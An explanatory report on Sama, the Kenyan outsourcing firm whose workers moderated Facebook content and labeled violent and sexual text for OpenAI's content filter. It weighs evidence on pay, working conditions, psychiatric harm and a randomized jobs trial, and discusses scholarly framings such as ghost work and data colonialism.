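# Sama and the Debate over Hidden Labor in AI Safety Training

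## What Sama's workers did for OpenAI and Meta

Sama was a data annotation company with headquarters in San Francisco and offices in Kenya and Uganda. Data annotation, or labeling, means marking text, images or video with categories so that a model can learn from them. Leila Janah founded the company in 2008 as a nonprofit called Samasource. It began converting to a for-profit business in 2019 and shortened its name to Sama in 2021. Its clients included Google, Microsoft and Meta. Sama became controversial for two lines of work. From 2019 its employees in Nairobi moderated posts for Facebook, and in 2021 and 2022 a much smaller group labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was liquidating, and cited lawsuits.

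Sama comes up in arguments about AI safety because of its work for OpenAI. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that would not repeat the worst material on the internet, and to build one it first needed people to read samples of that material.

### Impact sourcing

Sama's business model was impact sourcing, which means outsourcing work to disadvantaged people with the stated aim of reducing poverty. Its executives often said that the best way to help poor countries was to "give work, not aid". The company said it hired many of its workers from Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, and had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

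In a 2018 BBC interview, Janah argued that Sama had to avoid wages that would distort local labor markets, and that paying substantially more "would throw everything off". Sama therefore set pay by what Nairobi employers offered, even though it sold labor to some of the richest companies in the world. Whether that pay was generous depends on what it is compared with. Three MIT researchers found in 2021 that the average Sama salary, with benefits, was about 2.5 times the Kenyan minimum wage. Sama's own pay audit found that its moderators earned double the local living wage, which is the pay needed for a basic but decent life for a worker and dependents. Workers said their pay covered basic living costs but left nothing to save. The MIT average covers the whole company and includes benefits, so even if accurate, it may be a poor guide to a junior employee's monthly take-home pay.

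### Moderating Facebook from Nairobi

Meta, Facebook's parent company, first hired Sama in 2017 for data labeling, which employed around 1,500 people, according to *Kenya: Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*, a press report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Within two years Sama had also taken on content moderation, reviewing users' posts to decide whether they broke a platform's rules. Nearly 200 moderators in one Nairobi office covered Sub-Saharan Africa and together spoke at least 11 African languages.

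TIME magazine's February 2022 article *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* described that office using interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour after tax, and those Sama had recruited from other African countries took home about $2.20. Each moderator had a target of roughly 50 seconds per item, regardless of the video's length, and had to decide correctly at least 84% of the time. At that speed, a moderator would review nearly 580 items in an eight-hour day. Facebook had said publicly in 2018 that it required no set number of reviews, and a Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company asks contractors to let moderators take the time they need. Sama did not answer questions about its targets.

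Several moderators said they had not known what the job was when they accepted it. Two had answered advertisements for call center agents. In July 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led more than 100 colleagues in a petition to Sama. They threatened to strike and asked for several changes, including doubling everyone's pay. Sama suspended Motaung within days and fired him in August, accusing him of bullying colleagues and endangering its relationship with Facebook. He denied the bullying and said he had been preparing papers to register a union. Sama said that no strike or labor action took place, and that its executives flew in from San Francisco to hear the staff's concerns.

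Two weeks after the article appeared, Sama raised the moderators' pay by 30% to 50%. The lowest-paid would now take home about $2.20 an hour, as Perrigo (2022) reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*. The size and timing of the raise are hard to reconcile with Sama's earlier view that its pay was already well above local market rates.

### How labeled passages become a content filter

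Sama's workers on the OpenAI project labeled examples to train a content filter, rather than deciding whether individual posts stayed up, as moderators do. A content filter is a classifier that detects harmful text or images in a model's training data or output. OpenAI needed one because GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text and sometimes produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. Even a team of hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that dataset by hand.

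*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI built such a filter. The paper is good evidence about the method, but it does not name the "data vendors" that supplied the annotators, so it does not show whether Sama's labels went into that system.

The researchers begin with a taxonomy of five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three are graded by severity. Sex education material, for instance, falls in a grade that the filter should let through, while sexual content involving minors has the most severe grade.

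Next they choose which passages people will read. Picking at random wastes most of the effort because harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm. So they score a large pool of text with the current version of the filter, then select a mixture of random passages, passages with high scores, and passages with scores close to 0.5, where the filter's classification is least certain.

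Annotators then assign categories to each passage under written instructions. OpenAI's auditors recheck a sample, and borderline cases are settled in regular meetings. The labeled passages are used to train the filter, a small version of a GPT model. Its last layer has been replaced so that it produces eight scores instead of predicting the next word, one for each of the five categories and one for each of the three most severe grades. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. The improved filter then scores a new pool of text, and the cycle repeats.

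The human labels make a large difference. Markov and colleagues scored their filters from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching harmful text without raising false alarms. A filter trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labeled passages from OpenAI's real traffic raised it to 0.621.

The selection method also exposed annotators to more harmful text, an effect the paper does not discuss at length. About 40% of the passages the method selected contained at least one kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of passages picked at random. This made the engineers' search for such content about twelve times more efficient, but it also meant that annotators read about twelve times as much harmful text in a working day.

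A developer can use a finished filter to score what a chatbot's user types and what the model is about to answer, and block whatever scores above a chosen cutoff. The developer can also run the filter over a training dataset to find documents to remove, so that the next model never learns from them. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers' labels contributed to a detection tool that became part of ChatGPT and to efforts to clean the training data of similar tools.

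People working for OpenAI still read raw text to improve its models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked internal documents, that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

### Why this was not RLHF

The documented project that Sama's Kenyan workers did was filter labeling, although accounts of the case often say they did RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate more highly. The two are easy to confuse because both involve people judging text for a safety purpose and both fed into OpenAI's products, but they work quite differently.

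Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version of RLHF that produced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. For each pair the training minimizes

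−log σ( *r(x, y_w)* − *r(x, y_l)* )

where *y_w* is the answer the contractor preferred, *y_l* is the other one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. In the last stage the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

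An RLHF rater changes how the chatbot behaves, while a filter labeler trains a separate program to recognize a category of harm. The labeler doesn't influence which of two harmless answers the chatbot gives.

The two groups of workers also appear to have been different people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a competitor of Sama's. Among the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, followed by Americans, and the only African nationality was Zimbabwean. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that their pay was fair. Fewer than half the contractors responded, so the survey does not rule out a Kenyan rater. Nothing in the paper connects Sama with RLHF, but it covers only InstructGPT and does not establish who rated answers for ChatGPT later that year.

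The content also differed. About 7% of the training prompts in the ranking dataset were marked as sensitive, whereas the job of Sama's teams was to work with disturbing text.

### The OpenAI contracts

Most of what the public knows about that assignment comes from one TIME article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. The documents are strong evidence for the contracts, rates and dates. The article's description of what the work was like relies on these four people, out of about three dozen. Their accounts agree with each other on the main points but conflict with Sama's on several.

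OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Starting in November 2021, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text. Much of the text apparently came from the internet, and some of it described sexual abuse and extreme violence in graphic detail. Sama split the workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages were hard to classify. One labeler could not tell whether a story that began with an assault and later changed its tone counted as sexual violence. She asked OpenAI's researchers in writing, but the document that recorded her question contained no reply.

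OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Most of the workers were junior labelers, whom Sama called agents. Three employees said an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, with a bonus of about $70 for the explicit material. Together these come to about $240 a month, or about $1.33 an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts, which is close to the bottom of the range that Perrigo reported. Sama gave a higher range and declined to say which jobs paid the top rate.

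| Source and worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perrigo: agent | $1.32 to $1.44 | 11% to 12% |
| Perrigo: quality analyst | up to $2.00 | 16% |
| Sama: lowest figure | $1.46 | 12% |
| Sama: highest figure | $3.74 | 30% |

The two accounts differ mainly over the top of the pay range; at the bottom they are only 14 cents apart. Since agents made up most of the teams, the typical worker probably earned about $1.40 an hour on either account. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, though this comparison slightly overstates the receptionist's relative pay because the labelers' figures are after tax and minimum wages are normally before tax. Kenya has no single minimum wage, which makes Sama's claim to pay its moderators three times the minimum difficult to check.

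The most quoted fact of the case was the gap between the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid Sama and the $1.32 an hour some labelers took home. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. The gap is therefore not a measure of Sama's profit, which the published figures do not reveal. Whatever that profit was, no labeler took home more than 30% of OpenAI's hourly payment.

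Three employees said that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the figure was 70. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Workers would have nearly eight minutes for each passage at 70 per shift and about two minutes at 250.

OpenAI put the value of the shortened partnership at about $150,000, which at $12.50 an hour would pay for 12,000 hours, or some 1,300 shifts. That would produce about 93,000 labels at 70 passages a shift, or 200,000 at 150. A delivery of "tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure of 70 better. This rough check is weak evidence, because analysts rechecked the agents' work, more than one person may have labeled the same passage, and the number of passages workers actually labeled may have differed from the target.

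Sama and the workers also disagree about counseling. All four workers described lasting mental scars, and one said he had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to see wellness counselors, but said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said the claim about group sessions was incorrect and that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Both accounts could be accurate if Sama was describing the written entitlement and the workers were describing what floor managers allowed. A year earlier, a former Sama counselor who worked with Facebook moderators had described this pattern to TIME, saying that managers cited productivity when they turned down moderators' requests for breaks.

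OpenAI answered that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counseling, could opt out of any task without penalty and would have limited exposure to explicit content. Markov and colleagues likewise say that their own annotators could opt out at any point and had access to wellness resources through the vendors. In both cases OpenAI was passing on what it understood its contractors to provide, and neither its statement nor the paper mentions any check that they did so.

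### The image pilot and Sama's exit

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images and billed $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. According to a billing document, some were categorized as "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse images, which are illegal to possess in the United States.

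Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent additional instructions covering "some illegal categories" after work had begun. OpenAI said that it had never intended anyone to collect such images, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it did not open the files and so could not confirm what was in them. Sama ended the pilot, dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting, and also cancelled the text labeling. It delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

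Four employees remembered managers giving them another reason, the TIME article about Facebook moderation. The dates partly support this account. The article came out on February 14, and three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The pilot was also going wrong that month, so Sama had two good reasons to leave, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

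One Sama employee recalled that when managers said the company no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the team replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

Sama gave up the rest of its sensitive work a year later. On January 10, 2023, eight days before the OpenAI investigation appeared, it announced that it would not renew its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, a decision that eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi. In a statement that TIME printed that month, Sama cited the economic climate and said it would drop moderation and language work from March to concentrate on labeling images and video. It promised severance pay and twelve months of "well-being support". The German broadcaster DW reported in *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* that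 the dismissed moderators believed the real causes were their attempts to unionize and their complaints about working conditions. Some who had moved to Nairobi for the job also lost their work permits.

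## What later reporting, fieldwork and medical assessments found

The moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 supplied much of the later evidence. Three former Sama workers described their jobs on American television, and 144 former moderators had psychiatric assessments as part of a lawsuit against Sama and Meta. Soon after the moderation work ended, academics interviewed people who did Sama's ordinary labeling. An earlier randomized trial had measured how a Sama job affected the incomes of young people in Nairobi. Very little of this evidence concerns the team that labeled text for OpenAI.

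### The 60 Minutes broadcast

In November 2024 the CBS program *60 Minutes* interviewed Naftali Wambalo, Nathan Nkunzimana and Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, all former Sama employees. CBS News' written version, *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, also quotes Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, and five people who had worked for Remotasks, a Scale AI platform unconnected to Sama.

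The program put pay at $1.50 to $2 an hour, which Wambalo said was before tax and which roughly matches the payslips TIME had seen. In Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, a transcript of the broadcast, the workers said they often had only seconds for a complicated labeling task. They also said Sama pushed them to finish faster than its clients required, which Sama denied. Finishing early could cost them money, because a team that completed a six-month project in three months was not paid for the other three, though workers remembered being given fried chicken and soda as thanks.

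Wambalo said he had looked at violent and sexual material for eight hours a day and that it had hurt his marriage. Berhane Gebrekidan, who had expected a translation job, described flashbacks and said she now found it hard to hold a conversation. Sama replied that licensed professionals had provided counseling and that its pay was fair for the region, but it declined an on-camera interview. Meta and OpenAI said they were committed to safe working conditions, including fair wages and access to counseling.

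These three witnesses gave their names, which TIME's four sources on the OpenAI project had not felt able to do. But they are suing Sama and Meta, and journalists chose them, so their accounts are evidence of what happened to them but not a reliable measure of how common it was.

The broadcast also conflated two contracts. It compared the workers' $2 an hour with the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama. But the lawsuit is about Facebook moderation, and the images and videos that the witnesses described fit that job much better than OpenAI's text passages. CBS News gave no hourly price for the Meta contract, so its figures can't be used to calculate these workers' share of what Meta paid.

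### How many young Kenyans are unemployed

CBS News said unemployment among young Kenyans was as high as 67%. The figure is important to the story because it supports Wako-Ojiwa's argument that employers could offer almost any conditions and still find workers. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates employers, quoted a World Bank estimate of 11.9% for Kenyans aged 15 to 24.

CBS did not give a source for its figure, but the same number had circulated for years. Africa Check, a fact-checking organization, found that the closest match for a trade unionist's claim of 70% was an International Labour Organization estimate of 67% for ages 15 to 34 in 2014. In a Kenyan newspaper article, *Training offers hope as Kenya's youth face job crisis*, Njaaga (2025) attributed a figure of 67% for the same ages to the Federation of Kenya Employers.

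The wider age band cannot explain the gap. FRED's *Youth Unemployment Rate for Kenya*, a copy of the World Bank series, gives a rate of 7.3% for ages 15 to 24 in 2014, and Kenyan surveys find that people aged 25 to 34 are less likely to be unemployed than those in their early twenties. The 67% figure probably covers a broader group, such as everyone without formal work.

A newspaper made a similar mistake with Kenyan census data when it counted everyone aged 18 to 34 without work as unemployed and got a rate of 38.9%. Africa Check's *Data doesn't back media claim Kenya has East Africa's highest youth unemployment* explains that 13.77 million Kenyans were in that age group in 2019, of whom 8.4 million had work and 1.65 million were unemployed. The standard definition of unemployment leaves out students, people caring for family and anyone who has stopped looking for work, so the rate was about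 16% of those who were working or looking for work.

The rate in the World Bank series is now about 15% for 2025, much closer to Fairwork's figure than to CBS's. Good jobs can still be scarce when the rate is low. A Kenyan statistics official told Africa Check that people without proper work rarely stay idle and instead do things like hawking, which counts as employment. Wako-Ojiwa could be right about workers' bargaining position even though the 67% figure is poor evidence for it.

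### Interviews at three Sama centers

In April and May 2023, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited two Sama centers in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, at Sama's invitation. They reported on the visits in *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023). Sama had just stopped doing content moderation, so the study is a useful check on whether the complaints about the company were really about disturbing content.

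The researchers held 46 interviews with workers and managers, each lasting 45 to 75 minutes. Sama arranged most of them in its own meeting rooms, and some workers said managers had personally invited them. The researchers also found current and former employees without Sama's help, including dismissed Facebook moderators and people who had lost their contracts during attempts to form a union. Interviewing both groups helps, but the sample is still not representative, since workers picked by a manager are likely to be content or careful and dismissed workers are likely to be angry.

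The researchers had both documents and testimony on wages. Sama's staff had calculated a living wage for Kenya of 27,469 shillings ($201) a month for 2022. One worker's payslip showed base pay of 23,805 shillings, 13% less. A second worker reported 28,000, and a third said newcomers started on 20,000. In Uganda, the lowest-paid workers reported between 620,000 and 800,000 Ugandan shillings, all below the 819,495 that Sama had calculated for Gulu. A senior manager said that everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. That may be true, but workers can't plan a household budget around bonuses that depend on hitting targets. These few cases show that Sama paid some people less than its own benchmark, but not how many.

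Sama's managers told the researchers that most employees were probably on yearly contracts. But most of the workers the researchers spoke to had contracts of one or three months, and a few had contracts of one week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another assignment, sometimes for months.

Workers found it hard to resist the targets because they feared the bench. Sama's software recorded whether each worker was productive, idle or looking at another website. Workers who fell behind said that team leaders could keep them an extra hour without pay, or call them in for five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday. Workers whose scores stayed poor could be dismissed within about six weeks. Managers said that at any time Sama might have 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had finished its training course and 1,000 on the bench, so it could replace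 almost anyone quickly.

Workers at more than one center also said that male managers had offered women jobs, or job security, in exchange for sex. Others said that managers benched pregnant women shortly before their due dates to avoid paying three months of parental leave, and one worker said this had happened to five to seven friends. The researchers followed up with interviews on harassment and discrimination. Similar accounts from different sites are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance, but these interviews can't show how common the practices were. Nobody reported that Sama paid women less than men for the same work.

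Sama changed several of these practices later in 2023, and Fairwork has since checked in its audits how far the changes lasted. The interviews add to the earlier reporting by showing that people who drew boxes around cars also complained of low pay, unpaid overtime and fear of dismissal, and that these complaints continued after the disturbing work ended.

### The psychiatric assessments

The medical evidence covers only Facebook moderators. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 people in the lawsuit. Their lawyers filed his reports with Nairobi's employment court on December 4, 2024. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reported for CNN that Kanyanya classed 81% of them, or about 117 people, as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD),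 in which people relive traumatic experiences through flashbacks and nightmares.

Later accounts misreported these figures. Kenyans.co.ke's *Over 140 Kenyan Facebook Moderators Diagnosed With Severe PTSD* dated the diagnoses December 4 and called them all severe. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said he had examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work. Sama's moderation ended in March 2023, so most of the examinations probably took place in 2024, months before the filing. On *60 Minutes* in November, Nkunzimana had already mentioned a recent psychiatric evaluation. The timing also matters medically, because symptoms that persist a year after someone leaves a job are more worrying than distress in the final weeks.

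Selection could explain part of this high rate, because moderators who felt ill had more reason to join the lawsuit, and claimants who felt ill had more reason to volunteer for an assessment. But even if none of the 41 claimants who were not assessed had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would still be 63%. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, says that 260 moderators lost their jobs when the office closed. In an office of that size, the rate would be about 45% even if no moderator outside the assessed group had severe PTSD. It would be lower if many of the claimants had left before the closure, because more than 260 people would then have worked there in total.

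This calculation assumes that the diagnoses are right, which is harder to check. One psychiatrist made them for one side of a lawsuit in which each claimant wants 50 million shillings (about $390,000) for mental distress. They may still be right, and he said many of the moderators cried as they described what they had seen. A second opinion from a doctor neither side had chosen would still be very useful.

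The assessments also had no comparison group. By the time Kanyanya saw them, the moderators had lost their jobs and gone to court, and some had lost the right to work in Kenya. Any of these could cause anxiety or depression. A good comparison would be image labelers who lost their jobs at Sama around the same time but had never moderated content. Without one, it is difficult to tell how much of the depression the work caused. The evidence that the work caused PTSD is stronger, because its symptoms can indicate their cause. One medical record that CNN saw described frequent nightmares about content the moderator had reviewed.

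Meta declined to comment on the medical reports. It said that its contracts with outside firms set expectations about counseling and that moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white. Sama did not respond to CNN.

Foxglove went further than the filing and said the work had traumatized "100 percent of hundreds" of the moderators tested, but Kanyanya tested 144 people. His results are good evidence that moderating Facebook seriously harmed many people in the Nairobi office, though they are weak evidence of the exact share harmed. They are even weaker evidence about the OpenAI team, who read text for about five months at most, while some moderators watched videos for years.

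### The randomized trial of Sama's jobs

Sama's best evidence in its own favor predates these findings. For *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft randomly assigned 1,115 people who had applied for Sama's training course to one of three groups. The control group received nothing. The training group took the ten-day course in digital skills but could not apply to Sama afterwards. The referral group took the course and could then apply for a job at Sama, but still had to interview. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups are probably effects of the program rather than of ambition or talent.

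The MIT researchers surveyed people again after about 16 months and after about two and a half years. Fewer members of the referral group answered the 16-month survey, because many were at work when the interviewers called. The final survey reached about 85% of both the referral and control groups, so its results are more reliable. In the table, the figures for the two treated groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

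| Group | People enrolled | Monthly earnings (Kenyan shillings) | Unemployed | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 281 | 13,440 | 30% | 27 |
| Training only | 286 | 15,470 | 29% | 28 |
| Training and job referral | 548 | 18,410 | 20% | 33 |

The referral group earned 37% more than the control group, with gains of 60% for women and 26% for men. People in the referral group also had more savings and rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale. The training group's differences from the control group were too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the referral group's gain came from the job rather than the course. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for people it hired was probably about twice as large.

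The referral group earned 37% more but also worked 22% more hours, so their hourly earnings were only roughly 12% higher. The hourly gain was probably larger for those Sama hired, but steady work seems to have mattered at least as much as a better rate.

The trial also undercuts one of Sama's claims. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama advertised an average 3.6-fold increase in earnings when people joined. In the trial, the control group's average earnings also rose about 3.6-fold, from 3,686 to 13,440 shillings, though almost none of its members ever worked for Sama. People often apply for training when they are out of work, and many find a job soon afterward. The program's effect was the 37% difference between the groups, a good result for an employment program but far smaller than the increase Sama advertised.

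### Sama jobs and the local alternatives

The fieldwork supports the trial on this point. Workers who had been at other outsourcing companies in the region told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama was one of the better ones. One senior manager said its wages were 10% to 15% above the market rate. The researchers did not survey other employers, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from a study that is otherwise very critical of Sama. Together with the trial, it is fairly convincing evidence that a typical Sama job paid better than the job the same person would otherwise have found.

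The advantage may have shrunk over time. The trial required only a high school certificate, but by 2023 managers in Gulu said they preferred graduates, and nearly everyone the researchers interviewed there had a degree. Graduates usually have better alternatives. In Nairobi, however, Sama reported that 70% of the people it had hired through impact sourcing had previously lived on less than $1.90 a day.

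A Forbes article in July 2021, listed in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Forbes Covers IPA Study on Training and Tech Jobs Program in Kenya* (2021), presented the trial as validating Sama's "ethical AI supply chain". The trial is too narrow to support that claim. It ended in 2020, before the OpenAI contracts, and the researchers describe the jobs as image tagging and similar work for clients such as Google and Walmart. The higher life satisfaction it found among image taggers is not evidence about the well-being of workers who watched violent videos.

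Even if the trial had covered moderators, higher earnings would not have shown that the work was safe. Dangerous jobs often pay extra for the risk, as the OpenAI team's $70 bonus for explicit material did. A worker can sensibly accept such a job and still be injured by it, and someone who answers an advertisement for a call center agent has not agreed to that risk.

Whether the pay was fair depends on the standard. Sama's pay compares well with other local jobs but less well with the cost of living, since some workers' base pay was below the living wage that Sama itself had calculated. The trial did not examine how Sama and its clients divided the money, which is what most people who quote the $12.50 figure object to. A worker can be 37% better off than their neighbors and still reasonably object to low base pay or to how the money was divided.

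The television witnesses and the workers in the fieldwork agree about short contracts, pressure to work faster and the risk of complaining. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the academics also interviewed dismissed Facebook moderators, and some of the same people may have contributed to both accounts. The psychiatric reports and the trial describe different jobs, so both could be right despite their apparent conflict. Neither includes a clinical assessment of the people who labeled text for OpenAI, so the case that this work injured them still depends on what workers have told journalists.

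## How scholars use the case: ghost work, data colonialism and RLHF

Most scholars who write about Sama take their facts from Perrigo's article on the OpenAI contracts rather than investigating the company themselves. They use the case as an example of something larger, such as software that hides human labor or a new form of colonialism. A few AI safety researchers draw on the same reporting to ask whether distressed workers produce worse training data. Some of these uses fit the facts much better than others.

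### Ghost work

Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, introduced the term in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They use it for work that people do but users credit to software. In one of their examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and the app cannot match his selfie to the photo on file. A woman in Hyderabad has moments to decide whether the two pictures show the same man. Neither the driver nor his passenger learns that she was involved.

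Gray and Suri studied workers in India and the United States who found jobs through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks for registered workers to pick up. They argue that better software will not make this labor disappear, because whenever engineers automate one task, they attempt a harder one that software can't quite finish, and they need people again. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile.

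The Sama case fits the part of the theory about visibility. ChatGPT users saw a chatbot that usually declined to produce abuse, but they could not tell from the screen that workers in Nairobi had read samples of such abuse. African Arguments' *The invisible labour of Africa in the Digital Revolution* uses the case to make this point, though it wrongly describes the OpenAI contracts as spanning three years.

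The on-demand part of the idea of ghost work fits Sama badly. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outsourcing companies, where human managers direct the staff, from platforms, where software does much of the managing. Sama was an outsourcing company with offices, shifts and team leaders. The researchers surveyed 81 data workers, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. More than half of those who answered a question about location had worked only on site. A union circulated the survey and 83% of respondents were unemployed, so the results are better evidence of how companies organized the work than of how many workers had bad experiences.

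The distinction affects whom workers can hold responsible. Platform workers often struggle to show that they have an employer. Sama's moderators had one, so Daniel Motaung could petition it and it could fire him. But Sama's employees had less security than the word "employee" suggests. Of the 15 respondents who reported contracts shorter than three months, 14 had worked at Sama.

Pidoux and colleagues, five of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union and three of those five had worked for Sama, also object to labels such as "invisible" and "underclass", a word in the subtitle of Gray and Suri's book. They argue that these labels can undermine workers who are demanding respect for their skills. They draw on Axel Honneth, a German philosopher who argues that people's self-esteem depends partly on how much others value their work. On this view, the workers object to their conditions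 rather than to the work, and they want it to count as a skilled occupation. Pidoux and colleagues themselves describe the supply chain as "invisible", which is fair, but the word doesn't suit workers who had already told their stories on American television.

### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, developed the theory of data colonialism. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they argue that companies now appropriate human life by turning it into data, much as colonial powers appropriated land. They say they do not mean this as a metaphor. Historic colonialism supplied resources that made industrial capitalism possible, and they expect data to do the same for a later stage of capitalism. This appropriation happens through what they call data relations, the arrangements between people and institutions that make daily life available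 as data for profit. They expect these to become as normal as labor relations.

A Sama employee who labels text for a wage is in a labor relation, which Couldry and Mejias distinguish from data colonialism. According to the Swiss magazine Horizons, they said at a conference in Zurich that data colonialism is based "not on the extraction of natural resources or labour". A definition of theirs quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024) also concerns the appropriation of human life through data. Their 2019 survey of the industry lists device makers, platforms and data brokers, but no labeling contractors.

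The theory also has trouble explaining why the work went to Nairobi. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), Couldry and Mejias write that data colonialism can occur anywhere, because human life is everywhere, and that its two poles are China and the West. A Facebook user in Ohio is therefore as much a source of data as one in Kenya. Some contributors to *Critiques of Data Colonialism* (Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in *Dialogues in Data Power*, warn that the concept can obscure the difference between Western consumers and the labor markets of post-colonial states where people produce data.

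Paid labeling sometimes involves user data. *AI and the Exploitation of Kenyan Workers* (2026), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post based on news reports, describes Sama employees reviewing raw and often graphic footage from Meta's camera glasses. Data colonialism describes what happened to the people whose lives the glasses recorded, but scholars need another argument to cover the employees paid to watch the footage.

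Users can also do labelers' work without pay. The Social Science Research Council gives the example of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect feedback that a company would otherwise pay for. This extends the theory toward users' unpaid labor rather than contractors' wages.

### Arguments that connect colonialism to paid labeling

Arguments linking AI labor to colonialism usually start with Aníbal Quijano, a Peruvian sociologist who used "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. He argued that colonial economies reserved wages and authority mainly for white people and assigned forced labor to others, and that a global hierarchy of jobs survived independence. Scholars who apply this to AI describe an international division of digital labor, in which rich countries keep most of the secure, well-paid engineering jobs and poorer countries get much of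 the mining, content moderation and data labeling. Sama's work for OpenAI is one of their main examples.

This version fits the case much better, because it concerns labor and offers a reason for the work's location. But ordinary wage differences would send the work to nearly the same places. A defender can plausibly reply that colonial history helped create those differences, but facts about Sama can't show whether it did. A better test would compare countries with similar wages and different colonial histories.

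Pidoux and colleagues point out that outsourcing often follows old colonial ties, as when French companies send work to Madagascar. Sama's colonial link is less direct, since the company was American and Kenya had been a British colony. But English is an official language in Kenya largely because of British rule, and knowing English made Kenyan workers useful to a company with English text to label.

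They also use the phrase "digital apartheid", which they credit to the researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. The argument is that African workers clean up the internet for users in richer countries, while platforms leave Africans exposed to hate speech and incitement in their own languages. The OpenAI project fits the first part of this argument. The Facebook work fits that part less well, since Sama's Nairobi moderators reviewed posts from Sub-Saharan Africa and were mostly protecting African users, though fewer than 200 of them covered the whole region.

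The paper's map of the industry shows 17 companies with a presence in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and mainly North American and European clients. The map supports the claim about where the work flows, although the authors had client information for only seven companies. The paper's staff numbers are unreliable. It lists Africashore as having more than three million employees, which would make it a larger employer than Walmart.

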